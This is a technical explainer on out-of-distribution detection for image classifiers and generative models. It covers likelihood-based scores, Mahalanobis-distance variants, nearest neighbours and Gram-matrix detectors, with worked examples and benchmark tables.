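The score is the number of bits the model needs to encode an input minus the input's compressed size L(x), both in bits per dimension, and a higher score means a more unusual input. Suppose a CIFAR-10 model needs 3.5 bits for a frog and 2.4 for a house number, while the compressor needs 4.5 and 2.6. The scores are −1.0 and −0.2, so the house number is now more unusual. The score is also a likelihood ratio, because a compressor that uses L bits implicitly assigns a probability of 2^(−L).

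With Glow, the correction raised the AUROC on SVHN from 8.3% to 95.0%. It helped less with images about as complex as CIFAR-10's. With PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, the AUROC on CIFAR-100 rose only from 52.6% to 53.5%, and on Tiny ImageNet it fell from 64.2% to 58.9%. Glow did better on CIFAR-100, at 73.6%, but this figure is probably inflated because the comparison used the model's own training images as the familiar group. Against that group, even held-out CIFAR-10 images had an AUROC of 61.8%, where an ideal detector would get 50%.

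Both corrections can also make a working detector fail. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) compares them on a variational autoencoder trained on FashionMNIST. The table gives AUROC. LSUN is a set of scene photographs.

| OOD images | Likelihood | Likelihood ratio | Complexity correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16.5% | 86.4% | 93.2% |
| SVHN | 99.8% | 54.6% | 99.9% |
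| LSUN | 100% | 99.1% | 50.8% |
| Random noise | 100% | 100% | 49.0% |

Noise is difficult for both the model and the compressor, so subtracting one score from the other probably removes the evidence that the input is unfamiliar. A user who doesn't know what kind of novelty to expect can't tell from this table which score to choose.

### Errors in the fitted model

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute these failures to the models and challenge the idea that relevant OOD inputs lie in high-density regions of the true distribution. For example, if an image of a house number could never come from the CIFAR-10 distribution, its true density under that distribution is zero, and any high density a model assigns to it is an estimation error.

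A rough calculation suggests how small the error could be. Suppose a model is perfect for CIFAR-10, except that it gives a share ε of its total probability to house numbers, spread as a good SVHN model would spread it. The Glow that Nalisnick and colleagues trained on SVHN needed 2.057 bits per dimension for house numbers. The mixed model would need about

2.057 + log₂(1/ε) / 3,072

For ε = 2^(−1000), this is 2.38 bits, almost exactly the value measured for the CIFAR-10 model. Such a model would never generate a house number in practice, and its likelihood on CIFAR-10 would be almost unchanged. Images of house numbers are so predictable that they occupy a tiny volume, so even a minute share of the probability gives them a high density.

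This makes the typicality and estimation-error accounts more compatible than they sound, because the model can correctly assign house numbers almost no probability and still give them far too much density. It also explains why ordinary training doesn't correct the error. Training measures fit on the training images, and removing the error would not improve that fit.

*Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) argues that many different density models fit the same training data, so the likelihood that any one of them assigns to an unfamiliar input is unreliable. One response is to train several models and score each input by its average log-likelihood minus the variance across the models. When Ren and colleagues tried this with five models to distinguish images of clothing from images of digits, the AUROC was only 22.1%. If the models all assign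 high likelihoods to simple images, the variance on those images will tend to be low, so subtracting it changes the score little.

### Density depends on the coordinates

Even a perfect model would not settle the matter, according to Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. If u = f(x) is an invertible change of coordinates, then in one dimension

p_U(u) = p_X(x) / |f′(x)|

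Transforming a variable with a function f lowers its density where f stretches the axis and raises it where f squeezes the axis. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x, so values near 0 look unusual. If u = x², we divide the density of x by the slope of u, which is also 2x, so u has density 1 everywhere. If v = x⁴, the slope is 4x³ and the density of v is 1/(2x²), which is highest near 0, where the density of x was lowest.

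| Point | Density of x | Density of u = x² | Density of v = x⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 50 |
| x = 0.9 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.62 |

All three columns describe the same data without losing information. The more unusual point is 0.1 in the first column and 0.9 in the third, while the second gives no ranking. The typicality test also fails, because every point has exactly the average log density in the u coordinates.

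Le Lan and Dinh prove that, for a positive density and almost any continuous score, some change of coordinates makes the new density equal to that score. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can even swap the densities of a normal point and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. They conclude that density-based detection always relies on an assumption about which coordinates are suitable, and that researchers rarely state it. The pixel values in a photograph already depend on choices made in designing the camera and processing the image.

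One reply is that if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, as Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath assume, unfamiliar inputs have a density of zero in any coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh answer that adding even slight Gaussian noise to either dataset makes them overlap. Another reply is that digital images have discrete values, and relabelling a discrete value doesn't change its probability. Le Lan and Dinh accept this, but point out that the choice of categories is arbitrary. The PixelCNN in the 2018 experiments assigned probabilities to discrete pixel values and still showed the reversal, so coordinates can't fully explain it.

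Likelihood ratios are a better solution, because a change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor. If the background in the example is uniform in x, the ratio in the original coordinates is 2x / 1 = 2x. In the u coordinates, the background has density 1/(2x), and the ratio is 1 / (1/(2x)) = 2x again. Zhang and Wischik argue on such grounds in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that the ratio is a principled method, not just a fix for a faulty score.

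Using a likelihood ratio requires choosing a background distribution, which amounts to guessing what OOD inputs look like. Using likelihood alone makes this guess implicit. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show that likelihood is the optimal detector if OOD inputs are uniformly distributed. But a distribution that is uniform in x is not uniform in x², so this result depends on the choice of coordinates.

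### Diffusion models and other recent work

Much of the recent work uses diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into data by removing a little noise at a time. Some versions also provide a likelihood. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) apply one to the features that a pretrained image network computes, instead of to pixels. They report that likelihood then performs on par with the leading detectors. This fits Kirichenko and colleagues' earlier finding that flows detect unfamiliar inputs better when trained on such features. The result also supports Le Lan and Dinh in a way, because the pretrained network supplies the assumption about which differences matter.

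A more accurate density model isn't necessarily a better detector. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) describes a Gaussian model that fits the familiar data well. Detection improved steadily as the experimenters made its covariance less accurate, and a modern diffusion model failed badly as a detector. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports that partly trained Glow models detect unfamiliar inputs as well as fully trained ones, and mostly better. Neither result refutes the estimation-error account, since a model can improve on familiar data without becoming more accurate elsewhere. But they suggest that ordinary progress in density modelling won't fix the problem.

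Results on scientific data are more favourable. *Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025) uses a diffusion model to score an input jointly with another model's prediction for it, log p(x, y_pred). Here longer training helped, and after 500 passes through the data the score clearly tracked the size of prediction errors. For complexes of proteins and small molecules, *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs* (2025) found that likelihoods ranked unfamiliar protein families correctly on eight of nine datasets. Complexity still biased the likelihoods, so the method also measures the path each input takes through the diffusion process.

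Other detectors check how well a diffusion model restores an input after noise is added to it, instead of using the likelihood. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) point out in *DUO* that this can fail because the model may restore unfamiliar images as well as familiar ones, or better. Their method also measures the sensitivity of the model's internal features, and they report an average AUROC about 6 points above the strongest competing methods.

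Two further proposals keep more of the information in a density model. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) maps each input back to a flow's noise and tests whether the resulting values look like ordinary Gaussian noise. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) argues that most remedies still reduce the model's output to one or a few numbers. It uses a probabilistic circuit, a density model built from many small distributions, and compares batches by the likelihoods at all of the circuit's nodes.

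## How does covariance expose unusual combinations of features?

A density model can be much simpler if it works on a small set of features instead of raw pixels. The simplest model that accounts for correlations is a multivariate Gaussian with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The matrix contains the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair, which measures how much two features rise and fall together.

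Suppose two features each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation in the training data is 0.9. Height and arm span are roughly like this. Someone very tall with very long arms is uncommon, but someone very tall with very short arms is much stranger. The squared Mahalanobis distance measures this:

d²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

For two standardised features with correlation ρ, it becomes

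d² = (x₁² − 2ρx₁x₂ + x₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

| Point | Numerator | d² |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 4 − 7.2 + 4 = 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.19 ≈ 4.2 |
| (2, −2) | 4 + 7.2 + 4 = 15.2 | 15.2 / 0.19 = 80 |

If the features are Gaussian, 95% of training points have a d² below 5.99. The point (2, 2) is within this cutoff, and about 12% of training points have a larger d², but (2, −2) is far outside the cutoff. A monitor that checks each feature separately can't distinguish the two points, because each value is two standard deviations from its mean.

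The eigenvectors of Σ show where the difference comes from. They are directions along which the data vary independently of each other, and each eigenvalue λ is the variance along one direction. In the example, the variance is 1.9 along the diagonal where both features rise together and 0.1 along the diagonal where one rises as the other falls. Both points have a squared distance of 8 from the mean, so the Mahalanobis distances are 8/1.9 ≈ 4.2 and 8/0.1 = 80. In general, if aᵢ is how far an input lies from the mean along direction i,

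d² = Σᵢ aᵢ² / λᵢ

An input that breaks a correlation between features deviates from the mean in a direction in which the training data hardly varied. Dividing by λ, the small variance in that direction, magnifies the deviation.

### From two features to a neural network

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) applied the Mahalanobis distance to the internal features of a trained classifier.

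1. Run the training images through the network and record a feature vector f(x) for each, such as the values just before the logits.
2. Average the vectors of each class c to get a class mean μ_c.
3. Subtract from every vector the mean of its own class, and calculate a single covariance matrix Σ from all the differences.
4. Score a new input by its distance to the nearest class, M(x) = −min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c). A high score means familiar.
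5. Do the same at several layers of the network and add up the scores with weights, Σ_ℓ α_ℓ M_ℓ(x).

Sharing one covariance matrix across classes makes it easier to estimate. Each CIFAR-100 class has 500 training images, fewer than the 512 final features of the ResNet that Lee and colleagues used, so a separate matrix for each class would have no inverse. At each layer, they average every channel over the whole image. This discards information about how channels are active together within an image, which Gram matrices keep.

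The argument for using Gaussians is that if every class is Gaussian with the same covariance, the class probabilities take exactly the softmax form. However, a softmax classifier need not have Gaussian features. In support of the assumption, Lee and colleagues found that assigning each image to the nearest class mean was about as accurate as using the network's own output.

They also shifted each input's pixels slightly, as ODIN does, but in the direction that reduces the distance to the nearest class. The table shows what each part contributed for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN.

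| Detector | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 67.5% | 89.9% |
| ODIN | 13.5% | 96.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance alone | 45.5% | 93.9% |
| With pixel shift | 7.7% | 98.3% |
| With several layers | 8.6% | 98.4% |
| With both | 3.6% | 99.1% |

The distance alone performed much worse than ODIN. The two additions improved it, but tuning them required OOD examples. The means and covariance come from training data, whereas Lee and colleagues tuned the layer weights and the size of the pixel shift on 1,000 familiar images and 1,000 images from the OOD dataset used in the test.

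They also tried tuning on adversarial images, which are familiar images altered slightly to fool the classifier, instead of OOD examples. This raised the FPR95 on SVHN from 9.2% to only 10.4% for a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, but from 8.1% to 58.1% for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. Their claim that the method keeps its performance without OOD examples therefore holds only in some cases. *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (2021) leaves out the weighted combination of layers because tuning on OOD data biases a detector towards the kind of data used.

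### The relative Mahalanobis distance

Near-OOD inputs are harder for this detector to identify. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) broke the distance down by eigenvector for a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10. Along the 120 directions with the largest variance, the CIFAR-10 images had clearly larger distances than the CIFAR-100 images. The two groups had similar distances along the remaining directions, but there were so many of these that their sum obscured this difference.

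Their remedy subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features without labels:

RMD_k(z) = MD_k(z) − MD₀(z)

Here z is a feature vector, MD_k is its squared distance to class k and MD₀ is its squared distance to the overall Gaussian. The score again uses the nearest class. Apart from constants, it is a likelihood ratio like the ones used to correct density models, with the overall Gaussian as the background. In directions that don't distinguish the classes, the two Gaussians are nearly the same, so their contributions cancel. The AUROC in the CIFAR test rose from 75.0% to 81.1%.

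On bacterial DNA, the relative distance also kept improving during training and ended at an AUROC of 69.0%. The plain distance reached 66.2% early in training and then fell to 53.1%, even though the classifier's test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7% over the same period. But after Ren and colleagues fine-tuned a large pretrained vision transformer on CIFAR-100, the plain distance did slightly better, at 94.4% against 93.1%.

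The subtraction can also hide a broken correlation. Suppose the two features have a correlation of 0.9 within every class and the same means in every class. At (2, −2), MD_k and MD₀ are then both 80, so their difference is zero. The relative distance is better suited to detecting new classes than to detecting a change in a relationship that all the classes previously shared.

### The residual outside the main subspace

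Another approach measures how far an input lies from the directions in which the training features vary most. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) calls the space spanned by the D leading directions the principal subspace P. It splits each feature vector x into a part inside P and a remainder x^(P⊥) perpendicular to P. The length of this remainder, ‖x^(P⊥)‖, is the residual. If P is the rising diagonal in the two-feature example, (2, 2) has a residual of 0 and (2, −2) has a residual of √8 ≈ 2.8.

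A detector that uses only logits can miss this. The logits are weighted sums of the features, and a network with more features than classes has directions in which the features can change without changing any logit. The residual, on the other hand, ignores which class an input resembles. ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines the two by turning the residual into the logit of an imaginary extra class:

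l₀ = α · ‖x^(P⊥)‖

ViM(x) = exp(l₀) / (exp(l₀) + Σᵢ exp(lᵢ))

The constant α is set so that the average l₀ on training images equals the average largest logit, so setting it requires no OOD data. A high score means the input is unfamiliar. Ranking inputs by this score gives the same order as ranking them by α · ‖x^(P⊥)‖ + E(x), where E is the energy score with T = 1.

Wang and colleagues tested ViM on BiT, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The table gives AUROC. OpenImage-O contains varied web photographs, iNaturalist contains images of plant and animal species, and ImageNet-O contains images selected because they fool detectors.

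| OOD images | Energy | Residual | Mahalanobis | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 81.1% | 97.7% | 97.3% | 98.9% |
| OpenImage-O | 84.8% | 80.6% | 83.1% | 91.5% |
| iNaturalist | 84.5% | 76.8% | 85.7% | 89.3% |
| ImageNet-O | 63.6% | 81.6% | 80.4% | 83.9% |
| Average | 78.5% | 84.1% | 86.6% | 90.9% |

ViM beat both of its components on every dataset. Its gain was smaller on datasets with small residuals, such as iNaturalist, where a score based on class probabilities reached 93.0%. On a vision transformer pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, ViM reached 96.2% and the Mahalanobis distance reached 96.0%.

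### Nearest neighbours

Nearest-neighbour detectors make no assumption about the shape of the data. They store the training features and score a new input by its distance to the closest one, or to the k-th closest. Suppose the training features lie evenly on a circle of radius 1. Their mean is the empty centre, where the squared Mahalanobis distance d² is 0. Every training point has a d² of 2, so the centre scores as more typical than any of them. A nearest-neighbour detector can flag the centre because the closest training point is 1 away.

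A nearest-neighbour detector usually scales every feature vector to length 1, which discards its magnitude, and then measures ordinary distance. This distance gives no extra weight to directions in which the training data hardly varied. If an input moves by 0.5 along a direction with a standard deviation of 0.1, its squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean can rise by 25, but its squared ordinary distance rises by only about 0.25. The detector could easily miss such a small change among hundreds of features that vary much more.

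### Non-Gaussian features and Mahalanobis++

The Waterbirds pictures show how the Gaussian assumption can fail. If the bird and the background are each coded as +1 or −1, distance can be measured from the overall mean. When 90% of the pictures match (r = 0.9), the correlation is 0.8, and d² is 1.1 for a matching pair and 10 for a mismatched one. The cutoff of 5.99 would flag every mismatched picture, which is 10% of the training data instead of the intended 5%. A cutoff chosen to accept 95% of the training pictures would have to accept the mismatched ones too, so checking how often they occur would require a test on a batch of pictures.

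In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) found related problems in large image classifiers. On NINCO, a set of OOD images screened to exclude ImageNet objects, a SwinV2 transformer with 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet had an FPR95 of 58.2%, compared with 31.3% for a less accurate vision transformer. If the features of a class were Gaussian in 1,024 dimensions, nearly all their vectors would have about the same length. In SwinV2, the lengths varied far more, both within and between classes, and the classes had noticeably different variances.

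Inputs with short feature vectors got small distances whether they were familiar or not. Plain images such as a single block of colour tend to activate a network weakly, so the detector often accepted them. The correction is to divide every vector by its length before estimating the means and the covariance, and to do the same to each new input:

φ̂(x) = φ(x) / ‖φ(x)‖

Here φ(x) is the feature vector just before the logits. The table gives FPR95, with ImageNet as the familiar data.

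| Test | Original features | Normalised features |
|---|---|---|
| SwinV2 on NINCO | 58.2% | 31.3% |
| Average of 44 models on NINCO | 53.8% | 42.9% |
| Average of 44 models on five OOD datasets | 42.5% | 34.9% |
| Relative distance, same 44 models and five datasets | 41.8% | 38.9% |

Normalising the feature vectors improved the plain Mahalanobis distance in 41 of the 44 models. Two of the three exceptions were vision transformers whose training already gave them well-behaved feature lengths. Across the same models and datasets, ViM averaged 41.9% and nearest-neighbour distance 48.9%. The nearest-neighbour method also uses normalised vectors, so the covariance must account for much of the advantage of Mahalanobis++.

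In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) divide each feature vector z by ‖z‖^β. Setting β to 0 leaves the features unchanged, and setting it to 1 gives Mahalanobis++, which scales every vector to length 1. They found that the best β varied between models and datasets. They choose β for each model from the geometry of familiar data, and report that this usually beats both fixed settings.

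### Small eigenvalues

The directions that expose broken correlations are the hardest to estimate. If the correlation in the two-feature example were estimated as 0.95 instead of 0.9, the small eigenvalue would be 0.05 instead of 0.1, and the distance of (2, −2) would double to 160, while the distance of (2, 2) would barely change. With hundreds of features, many such small errors add up.

In the extreme case, an eigenvalue is zero and Σ has no inverse. *Igeood* (2022) notes that this is common for the features of deep networks, so implementations use a pseudo-inverse, which gives zero weight to directions with no variance. If two features were perfectly correlated in training, (2, 2) would have a d² of 4 and (2, −2) would have a d² of 0, even though nothing like (2, −2) had occurred in training. A residual score would still detect (2, −2).

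Dropping the directions with small eigenvalues doesn't always improve detection. It would have helped in the CIFAR-100 test of Ren and colleagues, where the 120 directions with the largest variance contained the signal. But for a vision transformer pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, Janiak and colleagues found that the best detection came mainly from the directions with the smallest variance.

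### Information lost in training

None of these scores can separate two inputs that the network maps to the same features. A classifier is trained to distinguish its training classes, which doesn't require it to preserve other differences. If a network has learned to ignore backgrounds, for example, a distance computed from its final features won't reveal a new background. Some researchers go further and argue that distance in feature space is the wrong quantity to measure.

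Some evidence suggests that features can become too specialised. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, added a training penalty that pulls features towards their class means. Accuracy rose, but the average AUROC over three OOD sets fell from 94.8% to 93.7%. The drop is small, and part of the detector had been trained on images from one of those sets.

In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) found that scores based on class centres or decision boundaries did better when the clusters were tight. On fine-tuned vision transformers, most of the leading scores measured a residual or the error in reconstructing the features.

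### Which layer to measure

Early layers of an image network respond more to texture and late layers more to the class of an object, so the choice of layer affects which changes a distance can detect. When Lee and colleagues tested each layer of a DenseNet separately, earlier layers often detected unfamiliar images better than the last one. But Wang and colleagues found that including lower layers reduced the average AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance on BiT from 86.6% to 56%. Müller and Hein write that researchers have since moved to using only the features just before the logits.

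In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) compared layers for out-of-distribution detection in seven families of image models. They measured confidence at each layer, not Mahalanobis distance, so their results may not carry over exactly. The last layer was usually the best single choice, but averaging scores from three to six well-chosen layers worked better, especially for CLIP, a family of models trained to match images with text. Averaging gave almost no improvement for ordinary supervised vision transformers, and including too many layers made detection worse for some larger models.

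The best combination of layers also depended on the familiar dataset. To choose layers without OOD data, Meza De la Jara and colleagues try many combinations on unlabelled familiar images and keep the one whose scores are most concentrated. With ImageNet as the familiar data, this lowered the average FPR95 of one CLIP model from 42.3% to 30.7%. FPR95 fell from 57.3% to 25.5% on textures but rose from 37.4% to 45.6% on SUN, a set of scene photographs, so this method can make some kinds of novelty harder to detect.

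## What do Gram matrices add?

The Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues averages each channel of a layer over the whole image, which discards where in the image the channel was active. A convolutional layer, the standard building block of image networks, slides a set of small filters across its input. Each filter produces one channel, a grid of numbers that records how strongly the filter responds at each position. One channel might respond to stripes and another to the colour orange. Their averages could be the same for a picture of a tiger, where both channels respond at the same positions, as for a picture of a zebra beside a crate of oranges, where they respond at different positions.

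A Gram matrix keeps the difference. Let F be a matrix with one row for each channel and one column for each position. The Gram matrix is

G = F Fᵀ, so that Gᵢⱼ = Σₛ Fᵢₛ · Fⱼₛ

The Gram matrix entry for channels i and j is the sum, over all positions s, of the product of their activations at s. The following example has two images, two channels and four positions.

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | G₁₁ | G₂₂ | G₁₂ |
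|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | (1, 0, 2, 0) | (1, 0, 2, 0) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Image B | (1, 0, 2, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 2) | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Both channels average 0.75 in both images, and the diagonal entries G₁₁ and G₂₂ stay the same. Only the off-diagonal entry G₁₂ changes, because the channels no longer respond in the same places.

Papers often call these entries feature correlations, but they are not correlation coefficients, because the calculation doesn't subtract each channel's mean or divide by its standard deviation. The correlation coefficient between the two channels is 1 in image A and −0.82 in image B. If every activation in image A doubled, the coefficient would still be 1, but every Gram entry would rise from 5 to 20. A Gram entry therefore measures co-activation, which depends on both how strongly two channels respond and whether they respond together.

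The covariance matrix behind the Mahalanobis distance describes how features vary across many training images, while every image has its own Gram matrix at every layer. Shuffling the positions in the same way for all channels leaves G unchanged, so G records which patterns occur together but not where. This makes it a good description of texture, and programs that copy a painting's style onto a photograph use it for that purpose.

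### From co-activations to a detection score

Sastry and Oore (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, used Gram matrices to build a detector that checks for a mismatch between the class a network predicts and the activity that led to the prediction. If a network labels an image "dog" but its inner layers respond in ways they never did for training images with that label, the image is probably unfamiliar.

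1. Run each training image through the network and calculate its Gram matrices at every layer.
2. For each class, take the training images that the network assigns to it and record the minimum and maximum of every Gram entry.
3. Given a new image, find its predicted class and compare each of its entries with the range for that class. An entry v inside the range has a deviation of 0. Below the range the deviation is (min − v) / |min|, and above it (v − max) / |max|.
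4. Add up the deviations at each layer to get δ_ℓ, and divide by the average of δ_ℓ on held-out familiar images. Without this step, layers with many channels would tend to dominate.
5. Add up the results for all layers to get the detection score, and flag the image if the score exceeds a threshold that 95% of familiar images stay below.

Suppose G₁₂ ranged from 4 to 6 in training for the predicted class. Image A has an entry of 5 and a deviation of 0. Image B has an entry of 0 and a deviation of (4 − 0) / 4 = 1. If the average deviation at that layer is 0.1 on held-out images, image B gets 10 points from this layer. Doubling image A's activations raises its entry to 20 and its deviation to (20 − 6) / 6 ≈ 2.3, so it gets a higher score than image B even though its channels are still perfectly correlated.

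Sastry and Oore found that many tiny activations could add up to an ordinary-looking entry and so hide an unfamiliar image. They therefore also use higher-order Gram matrices:

Gᵖ = (Fᵖ (Fᵖ)ᵀ)^(1/p)

The powers and the root apply to each number separately, and p runs from 1 to 10. As p grows, the largest product at any single position increasingly determines the entry. Suppose two channels both have an activation of 0.2 at a hundred positions in one image, and an activation of 2 at a single position in another. The entry is 4 for both images at order 1, but at order 10 it is about 0.06 for the first image and 4 for the second.

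A layer with 512 channels has 131,328 different Gram entries at each order. To save time and memory, Sastry and Oore add up each row of the matrix and compare the 512 sums instead. They report that this changes the results by less than half a percentage point, and they used the row sums for their published figures.

The whole procedure works on an already trained network and, unlike the tuned Mahalanobis detector, requires no OOD examples.

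### The results of 2019

Sastry and Oore compared their method with the maximum softmax probability, ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector on 24 combinations of network, training data and OOD data. By their count, it was best in 15, tied for best in 6 and second in 3. The table gives FPR95 for two of the networks and includes some tests outside the 24, which used cropped images.

| OOD images | CIFAR-10 ResNet, Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 ResNet, Gram | CIFAR-100 ResNet, Mahalanobis | CIFAR-100 ResNet, Gram |
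|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 12.2% | 2.4% | 8.1% | 19.2% |
| LSUN, shrunk | 1.2% | 0.4% | 9.1% | 3.4% |
| LSUN, cropped | 18.7% | 10.2% | 35.2% | 35.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet, shrunk | 2.9% | 1.3% | 9.1% | 5.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 8.0% | 3.3% | 19.1% | 11.5% |

The Gram method's clearest advantage in the table, on SVHN with the CIFAR-10 network, is probably smaller than it looks. The table gives the Mahalanobis detector an FPR95 of 12.2% on this test, but Lee and colleagues reported 3.6%, and Papadopoulos and colleagues give the same figure. The 12.2% may be an error, since the AUROC is 99.1% in all three papers. The Gram method's FPR95 is lower than either figure.

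On SVHN with the CIFAR-100 network, the Gram method lost only to a Mahalanobis detector tuned on SVHN images. The Gram method's FPR95 was 19.2%, while the Mahalanobis detector's was 8.1% with that tuning and 58.1% without it, so the Gram method did much better when neither used OOD examples. The Gram method's other two second places were for networks trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10. It accepted 14.2% and 19.6% of the unfamiliar images, while the tuned Mahalanobis detector accepted 1.6% and 3.2%.

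Of the 24 comparisons, 18 use photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, so the tests are less varied than they seem. Cropped pieces of the same kinds of photographs were harder to detect. The biggest difference was for LSUN scenes and the CIFAR-100 network, where the FPR95 was 3.4% for shrunken images and 35.2% for cropped ones. Shrinking may leave fine pixel patterns that a texture-sensitive method detects easily. If so, part of the method's success comes from how researchers prepared the test images.

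Papadopoulos and colleagues combined the method with their version of outlier exposure. The FPR95 fell from 14.3% to 1.7% for a network trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, but only from 18.6% to 12.8% for one trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on SVHN. The outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn, which may explain why the first gain was much larger.

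### Correlation or activation size?

The diagonal entries of a Gram matrix measure only the size of each channel's own activations, and the off-diagonal entries compare pairs of channels. Sastry and Oore tested the two parts separately. They also tried replacing the range of each entry with its mean and variance, so that every departure from the mean counts a little. The table gives the average FPR95 over the 24 combinations.

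| Entries used | Compared with the training range | Compared with mean and variance |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal only | 4.6% | 13.4% |
| Off-diagonal only | 4.4% | 9.9% |
| All | 4.3% | 10.1% |

When the detector uses ranges, as the published method does, comparing pairs of channels adds almost nothing. A detector without the pairs does about as well as the full one, and it did slightly better on SVHN with the CIFAR-100 ResNet. The pairs help more when the detector uses means and variances. For example, the CIFAR-100 ResNet's FPR95 on Tiny ImageNet was 32.0% with the diagonal entries and 15.8% with the off-diagonal entries.

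Even this second result doesn't isolate correlation, because an off-diagonal entry also grows when both channels respond more strongly. A cleaner test would divide each entry by the sizes of the two channels:

Gᵢⱼ / √(Gᵢᵢ · Gⱼⱼ)

This gives 1 for image A, with or without the doubling, and 0 for image B. None of the twelve settings Sastry and Oore compared does this. The Mahalanobis distance has a similar weakness. Müller and Hein used it to show that OOD images become easier to detect when the images' feature vectors are just made longer.

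The method also worked on fully connected networks, which have no spatial positions, so co-activation at the same place in an image can't explain its performance there. Each unit in such a network has a single activation, so an off-diagonal entry is the product of two activations and all ten orders give the same number. For a network with one hidden layer of 300 units, trained on handwritten digits and tested on pictures of clothing, the method's FPR95 was 6.5%, compared with 55.1% for the maximum softmax probability.

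Sastry and Oore also built detectors from one part of the network at a time. Early layers separated familiar from unfamiliar images much better than late ones, especially in networks trained on CIFAR-100. Higher-order Gram matrices usually beat lower-order ones, with most of the gain reached by about order 4. Since early layers respond mostly to texture, these results suggest that the detector mainly responds to unusual strengths of simple visual patterns. They don't show that it works by detecting broken correlations.

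### Why CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 defeats it

As expected, a method that relies on early layers has trouble separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, because both contain small photographs of the same format with similar textures. The table gives AUROC.

| Network and test | Maximum softmax probability | Mahalanobis | Gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ResNet, tested on CIFAR-100 | 86.4% | 88.2% | 79.0% |
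| CIFAR-100 ResNet, tested on CIFAR-10 | 77.1% | 77.5% | 67.9% |
| CIFAR-10 DenseNet, tested on CIFAR-100 | 89.3% | 58.5% | 72.0% |
| CIFAR-100 DenseNet, tested on CIFAR-10 | 75.9% | 60.1% | 64.2% |

The Gram method did worse than using the network's largest probability in all four tests. At the usual threshold, the CIFAR-100 ResNet accepted 87.8% of the CIFAR-10 images, which is little better than guessing.

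This is partly because the method treats every value between the minimum and the maximum as equally normal, so an image can have values near the edge of thousands of ranges and still score zero. Sastry and Oore acknowledge that these ranges are a weak approximation to the true distribution and fail when the task needs a finer estimate.

Some changes that improve detection of far OOD images worsen detection of near ones. For both CIFAR-10 networks, higher-order matrices made CIFAR-100 images harder to detect, an exception that Sastry and Oore could not explain. Dividing by each layer's average deviation cut the mean FPR95 on the 24 far combinations from 9.6% to 4.3%, but it lowered the AUROC in all four near tests, including from 75.5% to 67.8% for the CIFAR-100 ResNet. This may be because the division reduces the influence of later layers, which usually have more channels and respond more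 to the class of an object.

Outlier exposure didn't remove the weakness either. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with outliers, the maximum softmax probability had an FPR95 of 26.1% on CIFAR-100 images, compared with 61.1% for the Gram method.

### Pairings that were rare in training

The Gram method is very good at detecting one kind of broken correlation, in which two channels that always responded together in training respond separately to a new image. The training minimum of their shared Gram matrix entry is well above zero, and the new image's entry falls below it. The Mahalanobis distance can miss this if it relies on a pseudo-inverse.

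But this works only if the correlation is nearly perfect. In the Waterbirds pictures with r at 0.9, one landbird in ten appears on water. The range for the landbird class therefore already covers the co-activations of landbird and water features, and a new picture with that pairing would usually not be flagged. A single unusual training picture is enough to widen a range, and adding more pictures never narrows it.

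DEEL's *Gram method*, the documentation page for a software library of OOD detectors, addresses this by replacing the minimum and maximum with quantiles. For example, a range could run from the 1st to the 99th percentile. More training data then makes the limits more accurate instead of wider, and DEEL reports better detection in its own experiments. Quantiles would exclude a pairing that occurred in one training picture out of ten thousand, but not one that occurred in a tenth of them.

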